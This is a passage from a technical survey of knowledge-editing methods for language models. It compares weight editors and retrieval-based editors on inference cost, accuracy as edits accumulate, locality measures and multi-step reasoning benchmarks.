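| 500 tokens | 8.3 s | 8.5 s | 1.03 |

SCR's relative overhead in time and tokens therefore depends heavily on the length of the answer. It is high for a service that returns bare facts and hardly noticeable for one that writes several paragraphs. An operator could reduce it further by having the first call return the number of the matching fact instead of its full text.

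### Retrieval from half a million facts

Thede and colleagues tested retrieval with a much larger store. They saved WikiBigEdit's question-answer pairs with embeddings of the questions. For each new question, they placed the two nearest pairs before it, and the model answered in a single call. With all 506,035 pairs in the store, inference time at most doubled in the five models they tested, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters.

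Inference time can therefore double without a second model call, which weakens any argument that relies on the doubling alone. But Thede and colleagues report the time for a forward pass, adjusted for batch size, whereas the SCR test measured the time to generate 50 tokens. A forward pass over a short question takes much less time than generating 50 tokens, so a retrieval step of the same length increases the time for the pass by a much larger percentage.

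Thede and colleagues attribute the added time to both retrieval and the longer prompt. Another of their experiments suggests that retrieval accounts for most of the added time. With 5,000 updates per time step, retrieving 100 pairs took three times as long as retrieving one. If the time rose steadily with the number of pairs, each additional pair added about 2%, and two pairs would add about 4%. Most of the remaining increase would then come from embedding the question and searching the store.

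The search used an approximate nearest-neighbor method, which organizes the stored vectors in advance so that it compares the question with only a small part of the store, but may occasionally miss the closest entry. An exact search compares the question's vector of 768 numbers with every stored vector. For 506,035 facts, this takes about 0.8 billion operations, a twentieth of what an 8-billion-parameter model needs for one token, so an exact search is also practical if the embeddings are on a graphics card.

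The SCR timings do not reliably predict retrieval times for stores of this size. Increasing the store from 100 to 1,000 facts added 0.077 seconds at k = 3. At that rate, retrieval from 506,035 facts would take about 43 seconds, which is far from the WikiBigEdit result. Comparing a question with 900 more vectors takes only about 1.4 million operations, so the increase must come from the software or from variation between runs.

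### Lookup in a codebook of hidden states

GRACE and HoReN leave the prompt unchanged and search a codebook inside one layer. Each lookup takes computation proportional to K × d, where K is the number of entries and d is the length of each key. GRACE compares the hidden state with every key once. HoReN multiplies by the matrix of keys three times, twice to move the query toward similar keys and once to find the best match.

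The table shows the number of operations per lookup and, in brackets, that number as a share of the operations Llama-3.1-8B needs to process one token. The counts apply if HoReN's keys have 4,096 numbers each and the search over text embeddings is exact.

| Stored edits | Text embeddings | HoReN codebook |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 million (0.01%) | 25 million (0.15%) |
| 50,000 | 77 million (0.5%) | 1.2 billion (8%) |
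| 506,035 | 0.8 billion (5%) | 12.4 billion (78%) |

A HoReN codebook would need about 650,000 entries before one lookup took as many operations as processing one token. By this calculation, lookup should add almost no time at 1,000 edits. Fang and colleagues, who developed HoReN, measured a much larger effect. Their results after 1,000 zsRE edits are in milliseconds per question.

| Editor | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B |
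|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 30 | 90 |
| WISE | 30 | 80 |
| GRACE | 100 | 330 |
| HoReN | 100 | 330 |

The codebook added about 70 milliseconds in the smaller model and 240 in the larger one. The likely cause of these delays is the way the software carries out the lookup, which better programming could improve. Arithmetic cannot explain them, because the delay more than tripled in the larger model, although its vectors are only a quarter longer and it ran on a more powerful card.

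Fang and colleagues also plotted the time per question for stores of 1 to 10,000 edits. HoReN's time stays within about 5% of GRACE's, so the extra step that helps it recognize rephrased questions adds little time. In theory, both methods' time grows as K × d, but a fixed software delay as large as the one above would hide most of that growth at this scale.

WISE avoids this growth because it has no list to search. In Llama-3.1-8B, multiplying by WISE's copied matrix adds about 117 million operations, or 0.7% of the work for one token, however many edits the copy holds. The variant that keeps several copies repeats the multiplication for each one.

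The amount of computation SERAC adds depends on its classifier. A classifier that embeds questions and edits separately can compute the vectors for the stored edits in advance, but one that processes them together must run once for each edit. If the joint classifier had 100 million parameters and each question and edit together were 24 tokens long, checking 1,000 edits would take as many operations as processing about 300 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model. But SERAC sends questions about its edits to a smaller model, which generates the answer faster than the original would.

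An earlier comparison by He et al. found no delay for GRACE. They timed ten editors on Llama-2-7B, and GRACE took 1.65 seconds per answer, compared with 1.64 for ROME and 1.66 for MEMIT. The caption of their table defines both inference time and edit time as the number of seconds needed to edit a fact. This must be a mistake, because ROME's edit time in the table is 12.0 seconds and its inference time is 1.64.

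The two results for GRACE are compatible. If the lookup runs once per question, a 70-millisecond delay would add only 4% to a 1.65-second answer. The table cannot show differences that small. AlphaEdit took 1.78 seconds, 8% longer than ROME, although both leave a model that does the same work per token. The edited models may have written answers of different lengths, or the timings may simply have varied. AdaLoRA was the only clearly slower method, at 2.20 seconds. It fine-tunes a model by adding small matrices beside the existing weights, and these add work to every token unless the operator merges them into the weights.

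### The check runs on every question

A retrieval-based editor has to check every question to determine whether an edit applies. If one question in a hundred is about an edited fact, the other 99 take longer without any benefit.

For the Beckett question, HoReN still compares the hidden state with every key. SCR still makes both calls. The first should output "no relevant fact", which takes about four tokens, or 0.07 seconds at the speed measured above. Retrieve-and-prompt without a threshold avoids the extra call, but the model has to process the irrelevant facts.

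An operator could save some of this time by skipping SCR's first call when the best match in the store has a very low similarity score, but questions that share a subject with an edit would still need the call.

### How many tokens each method adds

The question-answer pairs in WikiBigEdit average 13.6 tokens, so two retrieved pairs add about 27 tokens to a prompt. SCR also needs instructions for each of its two calls, and these take roughly 50 tokens per call in the prompts published by He and colleagues.

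The next table estimates the total number of prompt tokens for a question of ten tokens, counting both calls for SCR.

| Method | Prompt tokens | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, MEMIT, GRACE, HoReN or WISE | 10 | 1 |
| Two retrieved facts, no instructions | 37 | 1 |
| SCR, three retrieved facts | about 175 | 2 |
| SCR, ten retrieved facts | about 270 | 2 |
| IKE, 32 demonstrations | about 900 | 1 |
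| Every fact in WikiBigEdit | 6.9 million | 1 |

In SCR, only the first call receives all the retrieved facts. With k = 3, its prompt contains about 50 tokens of instructions, 41 tokens of facts and the question, for a total of 101 tokens. The second call's prompt contains its own instructions, one fact and the question, for a total of 74 tokens.

The figure for IKE is an estimate from the format of its prompt. Each demonstration contains a new fact and a question with its answer, or about 28 tokens if each part is as long as an average WikiBigEdit pair. The 32 demonstrations therefore come to about 896 tokens, not counting the labels that mark their parts. This is a modest amount of text for a current model, but more than 30 times as much as two retrieved facts.

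Commercial services usually charge more for an output token than for a prompt token, so counting only prompt tokens understates SCR's cost. When the first call returns a fact, the customer also pays for about 14 output tokens that users never see.

If an operator puts every fact in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's context window of about 128,000 tokens can hold roughly 9,400 facts of average length. All of WikiBigEdit would need about 54 times that many tokens.

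### What prompt caching saves

Prompt caching, which many model servers and commercial services now offer, reduces the computation needed for repeated text. When a model processes a prompt, its attention layers compute intermediate results for each token. The server can save these results and reuse them for a later prompt that starts with the same text. The match must begin at the first token because each token's results depend on all the tokens before it. Putting fixed instructions first, retrieved facts next and the user's question last therefore allows more reuse.

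Caching saves SCR little time. It can spare the model from processing 50 tokens of instructions in each call, which saves about 0.06 seconds over both calls at the rate estimated from the latency test. Commercial services also tend to cache only prompts above a minimum length, often around a thousand tokens, and these instructions are shorter than that. The retrieved facts change from question to question, so the server can reuse its computation on them only when the same facts come up again in the same order. Caching doesn't reduce the number of output tokens, which probably account for most of SCR's extra time.

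Caching would help IKE more because its prompt is longer. But IKE chooses demonstrations that resemble the edited fact, so each edit needs its own cache. In Llama-3.1-8B, a cache takes up about 131 KB per token in 16-bit numbers, or roughly 120 MB for an IKE prompt. Caches for 1,000 edits would take up 120 GB, while the embeddings for the same facts take up 3 MB. It would make sense to keep only the caches for the edits that users ask about most. A fixed set of demonstrations, placed before the new fact, would need only one cache, but the demonstrations would no longer be chosen for their similarity to the edited fact.

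For a small and stable collection, caching can make retrieval unnecessary. A thousand facts come to about 13,600 tokens. The server processes them once and saves the results, which take up 1.8 GB, so each later question adds only its own tokens. The model still attends to all the facts whenever it generates a token. If its weights take up 16 GB, the extra 1.8 GB increases the data the card reads per output token by about 11%.

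The operator can add a fact to the end of the collection without affecting the saved results, but if they correct or delete one near the beginning, the server has to reprocess everything after it. Even if a model could accept a prompt containing all of WikiBigEdit, the saved results alone would take up about 900 GB.

### Editors that work in several steps

Some questions depend on more than one fact, such as "Which company manufactures the product that podcasts are named after?" MeLLo, the editor introduced in *MQuAKE* (2023), handles these one subquestion at a time. The model writes the first subquestion, "What are podcasts named after?", and a tentative answer. MeLLo then retrieves the nearest stored fact, and the model judges whether it contradicts that answer. If it does, the model adopts the stored fact. The model then continues with the next subquestion, "Which company manufactures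 the iPod?"

Each step might add about 50 tokens, of which the model writes 35 and the rest come from the retrieved fact. The model would then write about 70 tokens for the two steps of the podcast question before giving the final answer. At the speed in the SCR test, this would take about 1.2 seconds.

Retrieval also interrupts the model's output at every step. If the server starts a new call each time, the model must reread the earlier text. Suppose the instructions and worked examples take up 1,000 tokens and the podcast question needs three calls. The model would then read 1,000, 1,050 and 1,100 tokens, or 3,150 in total. Prompt caching can avoid this rereading because each prompt begins with the whole of the previous one. With the instructions already in the cache, the model would process only the user's question and the text added at each step.

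According to *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025), PokeMQA, another multi-step editor, splits up the question and consults a scope classifier that is separate from the language model. This can reduce the text that the large model writes, but the classifier must run for each subquestion. In both designs, a four-step question takes about twice as much of this extra work as a two-step one.

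## How accuracy changes as edits accumulate

ROME and MEMIT both handle a single edit well, and MEMIT can insert 10,000 facts in one batch. When edits are made one after another, ROME fails after a few dozen and MEMIT fails somewhere between 100 and 1,000. Retrieval from a text store also becomes less accurate as edits accumulate, but it does so gradually and still works with half a million facts.

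### MEMIT's test with one large batch

When Meng and colleagues introduced MEMIT, they inserted up to 10,000 CounterFact edits into GPT-J. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity, so it is low whenever any one of them is low. The table gives their results for 10,000 edits, in percent.

| Model | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
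| Unedited GPT-J | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 |

ROME's overall score of 50.3 is no better than chance on these two-way comparisons. The unedited model scores lower overall only because it doesn't give the false answers. The text that the edited models wrote is a better guide to their condition than these scores. Its similarity to a reference text from Wikipedia fell from 29.4 to 3.3 with ROME but rose to 40.1 with MEMIT. Fine-tuning did well on probabilities, but the resulting model wrote extremely repetitive text.

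ROME worked well for up to 10 edits and declined from 32 onwards. On zsRE, where the 10,000 edits were true facts, MEMIT reproduced 96.7% of them and ROME 21.0%. MEMIT also performed well in the larger GPT-NeoX, scoring 82.0 overall on CounterFact.

However, ROME made 10,000 changes one after another, while MEMIT changed each of six matrices once, in a single batch. The test therefore showed that batch editing works at this scale, but it did not show how well MEMIT would handle edits that arrive over months.

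### Half a million edits in sequence

Thede and colleagues tested that case by feeding all eight time steps of WikiBigEdit to five models in order. Before any editing, the models could answer only about 18% of the questions. On Llama-2-7B, the accuracy of ROME, MEMIT and R-ROME (a revised version of ROME) collapsed within the first few hundred edits. WISE absorbed new facts for longer, but its accuracy fell steadily over the first 10,000 edits to its pre-edit level.

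Retrieval did far better. It was almost perfect on questions in their original wording, because the store contained those questions and their answers. The rephrased questions are a better test, and retrieval answered 78.64% of them correctly. It answered 66.16% correctly when a language model had rewritten the question in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. Inference was slower with retrieval, and its advantage did not extend to questions that combine two edits.

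LoRA (low-rank adaptation), an ordinary fine-tuning method, also beat the specialized weight editors. Like AdaLoRA, it trains small matrices beside the existing weights, and merging them into those weights afterwards leaves inference time unchanged. This experiment used a rank of four, so the correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 32,768 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

LoRA learned new facts well for roughly the first 100,000 edits, but its accuracy then fell to the starting level or below. Thede and colleagues prevented this decline by averaging the adapter weights after each of the eight steps, with an interpolation weight of 0.25. This version learned more slowly at first, but after about 100,000 edits it was more accurate than plain LoRA and every specialized weight editor. It forgot little, and later training sometimes improved its answers about earlier facts. Higher ranks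 made training unstable and caused outright failure in Mistral-7B.

LoRA had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on all the facts in a step together, at least 26,790, and went through them ten times. This training can correct interference between facts as it arises, whereas ROME inserts each fact only once. The result supports using LoRA when an operator collects corrections and applies them every few weeks, but it is weaker evidence for using LoRA when corrections arrive one at a time and must take effect immediately.

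### When ROME and MEMIT fail

Ren and colleagues provide the most detailed record of the decline. They edited Llama-3.1-8B with facts from zsRE, one at a time. The edited model generated its own answers, and the researchers used a larger language model to judge whether these meant the same as the correct ones. Its judgments matched theirs on 96% of the 250 answers they also checked by hand. The table shows reliability in percent. The full set appears to contain about 1,300 facts, based on the reported percentages.

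| Edits | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 79 | 83 | – |
| 10 | 73 | 74 | 83 | 97 |
| 20 | 43 | 73 | 83 | – |
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 83 | – |
| 200 | 0 | 73 | 84 | – |
| 500 | 2 | 71 | 80 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 74 | 85 |
| Full set | 0 | 0 | 69 | 84 |

ROME loses nearly all its accuracy between 10 and 50 edits, close to the range in which it declined in GPT-J. MEMIT remains stable for much longer and then fails completely, though the exact point is uncertain. The table shows MEMIT at 71% after 500 edits, but in another experiment in the same paper it had already failed by then. In both experiments, it failed after 100 edits and no later than 1,000.

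In that second experiment, the researchers gave each edited model the facts that SCR would have retrieved, so the answer was usually in the prompt. After 100 ROME edits, the model still scored zero. The edits had damaged more than its knowledge of particular facts, since it could no longer copy an answer from the prompt.

Repeated ROME edits can destroy a model's accuracy on tasks unrelated to the edits. Ren and colleagues edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason step by step, and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. Its average accuracy was 53.5% before editing, 50.7% after 10 ROME edits and 0% after 100. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, its accuracy fell from 87.8% to 0%. Random guessing would score about 25% on ARC, so the model must have stopped giving usable answers. After 100 edits with AlphaEdit, its average mathematics accuracy was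 still 53.1%.

On the full zsRE set, AlphaEdit reached a reliability of 69.5% and a generalization of 55.5%, compared with 84.4% and 75.6% for SCR. The gap was wider on WikiData-counterfact, where AlphaEdit's reliability was 30.5% and SCR's 88.2%. AlphaEdit's results also depended heavily on one regularization coefficient. In a separate test on zsRE, lowering it from 10 to 1 reduced reliability from 66.7% to 37.2%. With Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, AlphaEdit's reliability after sequential editing was close to zero at every value tested, while SCR's was 80.7% and 88.4%, respectively.

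SCR comes from the same research group, so some caution is warranted about how well the group tuned the competing methods. But Thede and colleagues used a different retriever and different data, and they also found that retrieval did best while ROME and MEMIT collapsed. An external store is not enough by itself. GRACE uses one, and its reliability on the full zsRE set was 60.3%, but its generalization was 2.7%, barely above the unedited model's 2.4%.

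### A proposed explanation for the collapse

ROME doesn't protect earlier edits, which explains why a model loses them but not why it stops being able to do mathematics.

Ren and colleagues propose a geometric cause. They collect the hidden states that a layer produces for n inputs and find a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the states vary along each. The amount of variation along direction k is its singular value σₖ, and the typical size of a state along that direction is σₖ/√n. If an edit shifts the states by cₖ along direction k, the relative change is:

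Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ

Suppose hidden states typically have a size of 10 along one direction and 0.01 along another, and an edit shifts them by 0.1 along both. That shift is 1% of the usual size along the first direction but ten times the usual size along the second. Later layers then receive activations unlike any they received in training, and the distortion may spread from there. The sizes differ even more in real models. At layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest singular value is about 128 million times the smallest.

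Repeated edits increase the distortion. If every edit pushes the states in the same direction, the distortion after T edits is T times that of one edit. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that this is the worst case. Shifts in random directions would partly cancel, so their total would grow only with the square root of T.

The argument assumes that hidden states vary very unevenly across directions, that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation to hold, and that the directions stay the same as edits accumulate. Measurements support the first assumption but show that the third soon fails under ROME. After 10 ROME edits to Llama-3.1-8B, the ten strongest directions at layer 30 still closely matched the original ones, with a cosine of 0.97. The cosine fell to 0.27 after 20 edits and 0.03 after 50, and over the same range ROME's reliability fell from 73% to 2%. With AlphaEdit, the cosine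 was still 0.97 after 1,000 edits.

This is good evidence that collapse accompanies a reorganization of the hidden states. It doesn't show that collapse begins in the weak directions, which is the theory's distinctive claim. The direct evidence for that claim is less convincing. Larger values of Rₖ accompany lower reliability for MEMIT and ROME, with rank correlations of −0.96 and −0.86, but distortion grows and accuracy falls as edits accumulate, so the two would be correlated even if neither caused the other. For AlphaEdit, the correlation is only −0.20 and could easily be chance.

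In the theory, a relative change above 1 counts as a serious distortion, but this threshold doesn't separate edits that break a model from edits that don't. In most of the layers measured in Llama-3.1-8B, a single edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit exceeded the threshold in 4,095 of 4,096 directions. The model still works after one edit with any of these methods, and after a thousand edits it works only with AlphaEdit.

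Some of the measured shift may not come from the edits. At layer 30 of the DeepSeek model, the average shift was 7.19 for AlphaEdit, 7.20 for ROME and 7.19 for MEND, which computes its changes differently from the other two. MEND's shifts at the two neighboring layers were only 0.46 and 0.70. The agreement between such different methods at layer 30 suggests a common cause, perhaps numerical precision or the way the software recorded the states.

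Ren and colleagues describe the framework as "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a conclusive theory". They add that weight editing may still work under careful constraints or with better regularization.

### How retrieval loses accuracy

A text store doesn't collapse as edits accumulate, but each added fact is another sentence that the retriever can confuse with the right one. Ren and colleagues measured this by testing SCR on 100 edits with stores of 100 and 1,000 facts. The table gives reliability in percent for each k, the number of facts retrieved.

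| Stored facts | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 95 | 97 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 76 | 86 | 91 | 88 |

With three retrieved facts, reliability falls by nine points as the store grows tenfold. It was 84.8% when all 1,000 edits were tested instead of 100. Most of the errors seem to come from the retriever. With 100 stored facts, raising the number retrieved from 1 to 5 lifts reliability from 80% to 97%, so in about 17 cases out of 100 the right fact was in the store but not ranked first. With 1,000 stored facts, retrieving five recovers part of the loss. Retrieving ten does slightly worse, possibly because the model has more irrelevant facts to choose from, although a difference of three questions in a hundred could be chance.

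Accuracy falls more on rephrased questions, because their embeddings lie further from the stored sentence. At k = 10, generalization fell from 89% to 76%. Thede and colleagues observed the same problem at a much larger scale. Retrieval still answered stored questions in their original wording, but with each new batch of updates it did worse on rephrased questions about earlier facts. The old entries don't change, but they have more competition. In a small store, a loosely worded question about Humphrey's university may still lie closer to the Humphrey edit than to any other entry. After another 100,000 entries, some of them about other people's universities, others may be closer, and the right entry then drops out of the two given to the model.

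A perfect retriever would not remove every error, because the model also has to use the retrieved fact. With Qwen3-14B, SCR's reliability was only 49.3% when the store contained a single fact, which the retriever could not miss, but 85.4% with the full zsRE set. Ren and colleagues do not explain the difference. Perhaps this model is better at selecting a fact from a list than at confirming that a lone sentence is relevant.

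SCR can also apply a fact to a question it doesn't answer. On WikiData-counterfact, Llama-2-7B answered 29.7% of the locality questions correctly before editing and 11.6% with SCR. Mistral-7B fell from 31.9% to 22.2%. Llama-3.1-8B fell by less than two percentage points, so the drop depends on how well the model can ignore a sentence that is about the same person but doesn't answer the question.

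### Why locality figures disagree

SCR does much worse on a separate, stricter test, in which Ren and colleagues counted how many answers to locality questions remained identical, token for token, to those of the unedited model. After sequential editing, 46.0% of answers were identical with SCR, 67.2% with WISE, 1.3% with AlphaEdit, none with ROME and 100% with GRACE.

Yet in the main test on Llama-3.1-8B, SCR's locality score was 16.0%, slightly above the unedited model's 14.3%. The two results are compatible because the main test counts correct answers, and the unedited model got about 86% of these questions wrong. Editing can replace one wrong answer with another, or reword a right one, without changing the score.

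After a single edit with SCR, 64.7% of answers were identical and 65.3% of tokens matched. These figures are close, which suggests that SCR either leaves an answer alone or changes it from the first words on, as expected from an editor that sends each question down one of two paths. AlphaEdit's answers changed in smaller ways, with 38.4% of tokens matching after one edit but only 20.7% of answers identical. Every such change may matter to an operator whose software depends on a fixed output format, but a person who only wants the right fact may not notice most of them.

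GRACE gets its perfect score because the small radii that make it miss rephrased questions also keep it from affecting unrelated ones. But the score doesn't hold for every model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of locality questions that GRACE answered correctly fell from 14.3% to 10.9%, so some of its answers almost certainly changed.

The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of editor. The next table compares locality scores, in percent, from three studies. The third row is from *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

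| Study and test set | What counts as success | Unedited model | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, CounterFact, GPT-J | True object more probable than the false one | 83.5 | MEMIT 73.7 |
| Meng and colleagues, zsRE, GPT-J | Most probable answer matches the reference | 27.0 | MEMIT 26.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, CounterFact, GPT-J | Most probable answer matches the reference | 14.3 | AlphaEdit 3.6 |
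| Ren and colleagues, zsRE, Llama-3.1-8B | A judge finds the answer correct | 14.3 | AlphaEdit 8.4, SCR 16.0 |
| Ren and colleagues, token-level check | Answer identical to the original | 100 | AlphaEdit 1.3, SCR 46.0 |

Unedited GPT-J has a locality score of 83.5 on CounterFact when the true object only has to be more probable than the false one, and 14.3 when it has to be the model's top prediction. A locality score of 74 on the first test can therefore mean a loss of about ten points, while 16 on the second can mean no loss. Even the change from the unedited model's score is an imperfect guide, because a score that starts at 14 can fall by at most 14 points.

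The questions differ as well. MEMIT lost only 0.4 points on zsRE's unrelated questions but 9.8 points on CounterFact's questions about neighboring subjects.

### What newer weight editors achieve

Several editing methods from 2025 and 2026 aim to prevent the collapse, and they withstand many more edits than ROME and MEMIT. GEDIT, from Liu and colleagues' paper on geometry-aware regularization, makes two changes to MEMIT's formula.

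GEDIT's first change is to block corrections in the directions along which old keys vary most. It ranks the directions by this variation and protects the smallest group that accounts for a chosen share of the total, such as 85%. AlphaEdit's rule is stricter and allowed no correction in the two-by-two example. In that example, the first direction accounts for 80% of the variation, so GEDIT with an 80% threshold would protect that direction and make the correction in the second.

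The second change adapts the regularization to each edit. MEMIT's λ is fixed, so the share of the gap it closes, q/(λ + q), varies with the edit's key. Some edits fall far short of their targets, while others do more damage than necessary. Liu and colleagues found that MEMIT's usual λ of 15,000 was too high for Llama-3-8B, where many edits failed, and too low for GPT-J, where locality suffered. GEDIT sets λ for each edit so that q/λ is constant. If q/λ is 2, every edit closes two thirds of its gap. In the two-by-two example, the second output for the edited key would then rise from 1 to 2.33, and the output for the common key (1, 0) would not change.

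Liu and colleagues made 10,000 sequential edits in batches of 1, 20 and 200, and averaged the results over three orderings of the edits. When they made CounterFact edits one at a time in Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's efficacy, generalization and locality all fell to zero, but its performance did not collapse when they made the same 10,000 edits in larger batches. This helps explain AlphaEdit's better results elsewhere, since its developers also inserted facts in batches. Editing 10,000 facts in batches of 200 requires only 50 changes to the weights, so an operator who can wait has good reason to collect corrections first.

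Liu and colleagues report that GEDIT kept efficacy and locality high at every batch size. They also added each of GEDIT's two changes to older editors, which shows how much each change contributes. The table gives the results for CounterFact edits made one at a time in Llama-3-8B, measured after every thousand edits. EMMET's formula is nearly the same as MEMIT's, and HSE is a newer, related method. All three editors already had a term that protects earlier edits.

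| Editor | Original | With protected directions | With adaptive λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMET | Collapsed by 2,000 | Collapsed by 4,000 | Survived 10,000 |
| HSE | Collapsed by 7,000 | Collapsed by 10,000 | Survived 10,000 |
| AlphaEdit | Collapsed by 2,000 | Survived 10,000 | Collapsed by 5,000 |

Each change delays or prevents the collapse in all three editors, though not equally. An adaptive λ prevents it in the two that lacked a hard constraint, and protected directions prevent it in AlphaEdit, whose efficacy was then 77.8%. Changing weights thousands of times therefore does not inevitably cause collapse, although the experiments with ROME and MEMIT might suggest that it does.

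A model that survives many edits can still be damaged. In GPT-J, protected directions raised AlphaEdit's locality (its accuracy on neighboring subjects) after 10,000 edits only from 3.6% to 4.2%. The unedited model scored 14.3%, so more than two thirds of the correct answers about those subjects were still lost.

*ManiEdit*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), addresses longer texts, such as a paragraph or a piece of code, which do not fit the triple format. The editor has to choose the tokens at which to write the change. ManiEdit gives priority to tokens whose keys have a high kᵀC⁻¹k, which is q above, because a higher q allows less disturbance to old keys. Shifting a key's output by a vector r disturbs the old keys' outputs by an average squared amount of at least ‖r‖²/q. In the two-by-two example, the shift is (0, 2) and q is 1.25, so the minimum is 4/1.25 = 3.2, exactly the disturbance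 that ROME's correction caused. At the key (1, 0), where q is only 0.25, the same shift would cause a disturbance of at least 16.

ManiEdit also keeps each new correction out of the directions that earlier edits used. After 500 sequential edits, the model was within 1 to 2% of its original performance on most of six general tasks, while every other editor in the comparison had collapsed within 100 to 200 edits. But this protection limits how many edits the model can take. A key in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 entries, so no free direction remains once the editor has protected that many independent keys. A long text needs several keys, so the editor could reach this limit after a few thousand texts.

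MEMOIR has been tested on the most edits. Wang and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier editors over sequences of up to 15,000 single edits. But MEMOIR also looks up a stored record of each edit, so its success is partly due to retrieval.

These results show that weight editors need not fail within a few hundred edits, but not yet that weight editing matches a text store. GEDIT's main comparison covers ten other methods, all of which change weights or train adapters, and leaves out GRACE, IKE, SCR and plain retrieve-and-prompt. Liu and colleagues justify their focus by saying that external memories slow down inference and "struggle to scale to large numbers of edits". External memories do slow inference, but the WikiBigEdit results contradict the claim about scaling for text stores. Even MEMOIR's 15,000 edits are only 3% of the number that Thede and colleagues put into such a store.

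## Questions that require reasoning from an edited fact

A model can repeat an edited fact and still answer related questions as if nothing had changed. Even after a single edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, models fail most questions that depend on the edited fact without asking for it directly. Retrieval does much better when the answer depends on one stored fact, but a plain search hardly helps when the answer depends on two.

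### A two-step question

If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the answer to "What is the currency of the country of which Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen?" should change from the US dollar to the Syrian pound. The new answer depends on the edited fact and on an unedited one, that Syria uses the Syrian pound. Syria connects the two facts, but the question doesn't mention it.

A weight-edited model that answers immediately has to take both steps in one pass through its layers:

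1. At the last token of "DiCaprio", the edited matrix adds the new value to the hidden state.
2. The following layers turn that value into a representation of Syria as the country in question.
3. Later layers recall Syria's currency and pass it on to the output.

ROME's loss favors a value that makes "Syria" the next word, but it doesn't require that later layers be able to use that value to recall Syria's currency. The order of the layers matters too, because the model runs each layer only once per token. If Syria emerges at layer 20 and the model recalls currencies at layer 15, Syria emerges too late to be used in that recall.

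With a text store, the retriever compares the question with the sentence "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria". Both contain his name, so it will probably find the sentence, and the model then has to supply the currency from its own knowledge. If the operator has also stored an edit that gives Syria a new currency, a search that uses only the original question will probably miss that edit, because the two have little in common except the word "currency", which also appears in other stored sentences about money.

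### The tests that exposed the problem

Until 2023, most tests covered the edited fact, rephrasings of it and unrelated questions. *MQuAKE* instead built chains of two to four facts from Wikidata and edited one to four facts in each. In one case, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The model must then name the city where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. The correct answer changes from Emeryville, where Pixar is based, to Beijing.

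The main dataset has 9,218 such cases with invented changes, of which the experiments used 3,000. A second dataset has 1,868 cases based on real changes between April 2021 and April 2023. The datasets include only chains whose unedited facts GPT-J could recall one by one, so missing background knowledge cannot explain its failures. Each question was asked in three wordings, and a case counted as correct if any of the three answers was right.

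The table gives the results, in percent, on invented changes. The researchers edited the facts for one case at a time. They scored the unedited models against the old answers and the edited models against the new ones.

| Model | Edited facts recalled | Multi-step questions, direct answer | Multi-step questions, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | – | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
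| GPT-J, MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 |
| Vicuna-7B, unedited | – | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| Vicuna-7B, ROME | 99.7 | 6.9 | 12.1 |
| Vicuna-7B, MEMIT | 95.8 | 4.9 | 6.7 |

Unedited GPT-J answered only about 40% of the questions although it could recall every fact involved, so combining facts was already hard for it. After editing, it answered about 7%. The last column shows the effect of chain-of-thought prompting, which makes the model write out its intermediate steps. Once "Syria" appears in the model's own text, the second step becomes an ordinary question about Syria. The prompting raised ROME's score in GPT-J to about half that of the unedited model, so having to combine both steps in one pass accounts for only part of the problem.

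*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) introduced a second test, RippleEdits. It uses six criteria to check whether a single edit changes the other facts it should and leaves the rest the same. The table illustrates the criteria with edits to facts about DiCaprio.

| Criterion | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Compositionality I | The currency of his country is the Syrian pound |
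| Compositionality II | The lead actor of *The Revenant* is a citizen of Syria |
| Logical generalization | If an edit gives him a sister, he is her brother |
| Subject aliasing | "Leo DiCaprio" is also a citizen of Syria |
| Preservation | If an edit adds a second citizenship, he keeps the first |
| Relation specificity | His mother's name is the same as before |

A simple in-context method, which puts the new fact in the prompt, achieved the best results on RippleEdits. The benchmark covers only single edits and at most two reasoning steps. *ChainEdit* (2025), which tries to improve logical generalization, describes it as the hardest of the benchmark's six criteria.

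RippleEdits first checks whether each edit worked and then scores only those that did, so an editor that usually fails can still get a good score from the few edits that succeed. When *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied the test to 100 edits, the scores were based on as few as 18 edits in some conditions and as many as 99 in others.

### Why the edited layer matters

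He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested whether facts end up in the wrong layer. They used ROME to edit GPT-J and asked two-step questions from MQuAKE, with a prompt that discouraged written reasoning. The edit changed the first fact in the chain in 240 questions and the second in 359. The table gives accuracy in percent. The "edited fact" columns show accuracy on a rephrased question about that fact alone.

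| Layers edited | First fact edited: edited fact | First fact edited: two-step question | Second fact edited: edited fact | Second fact edited: two-step question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
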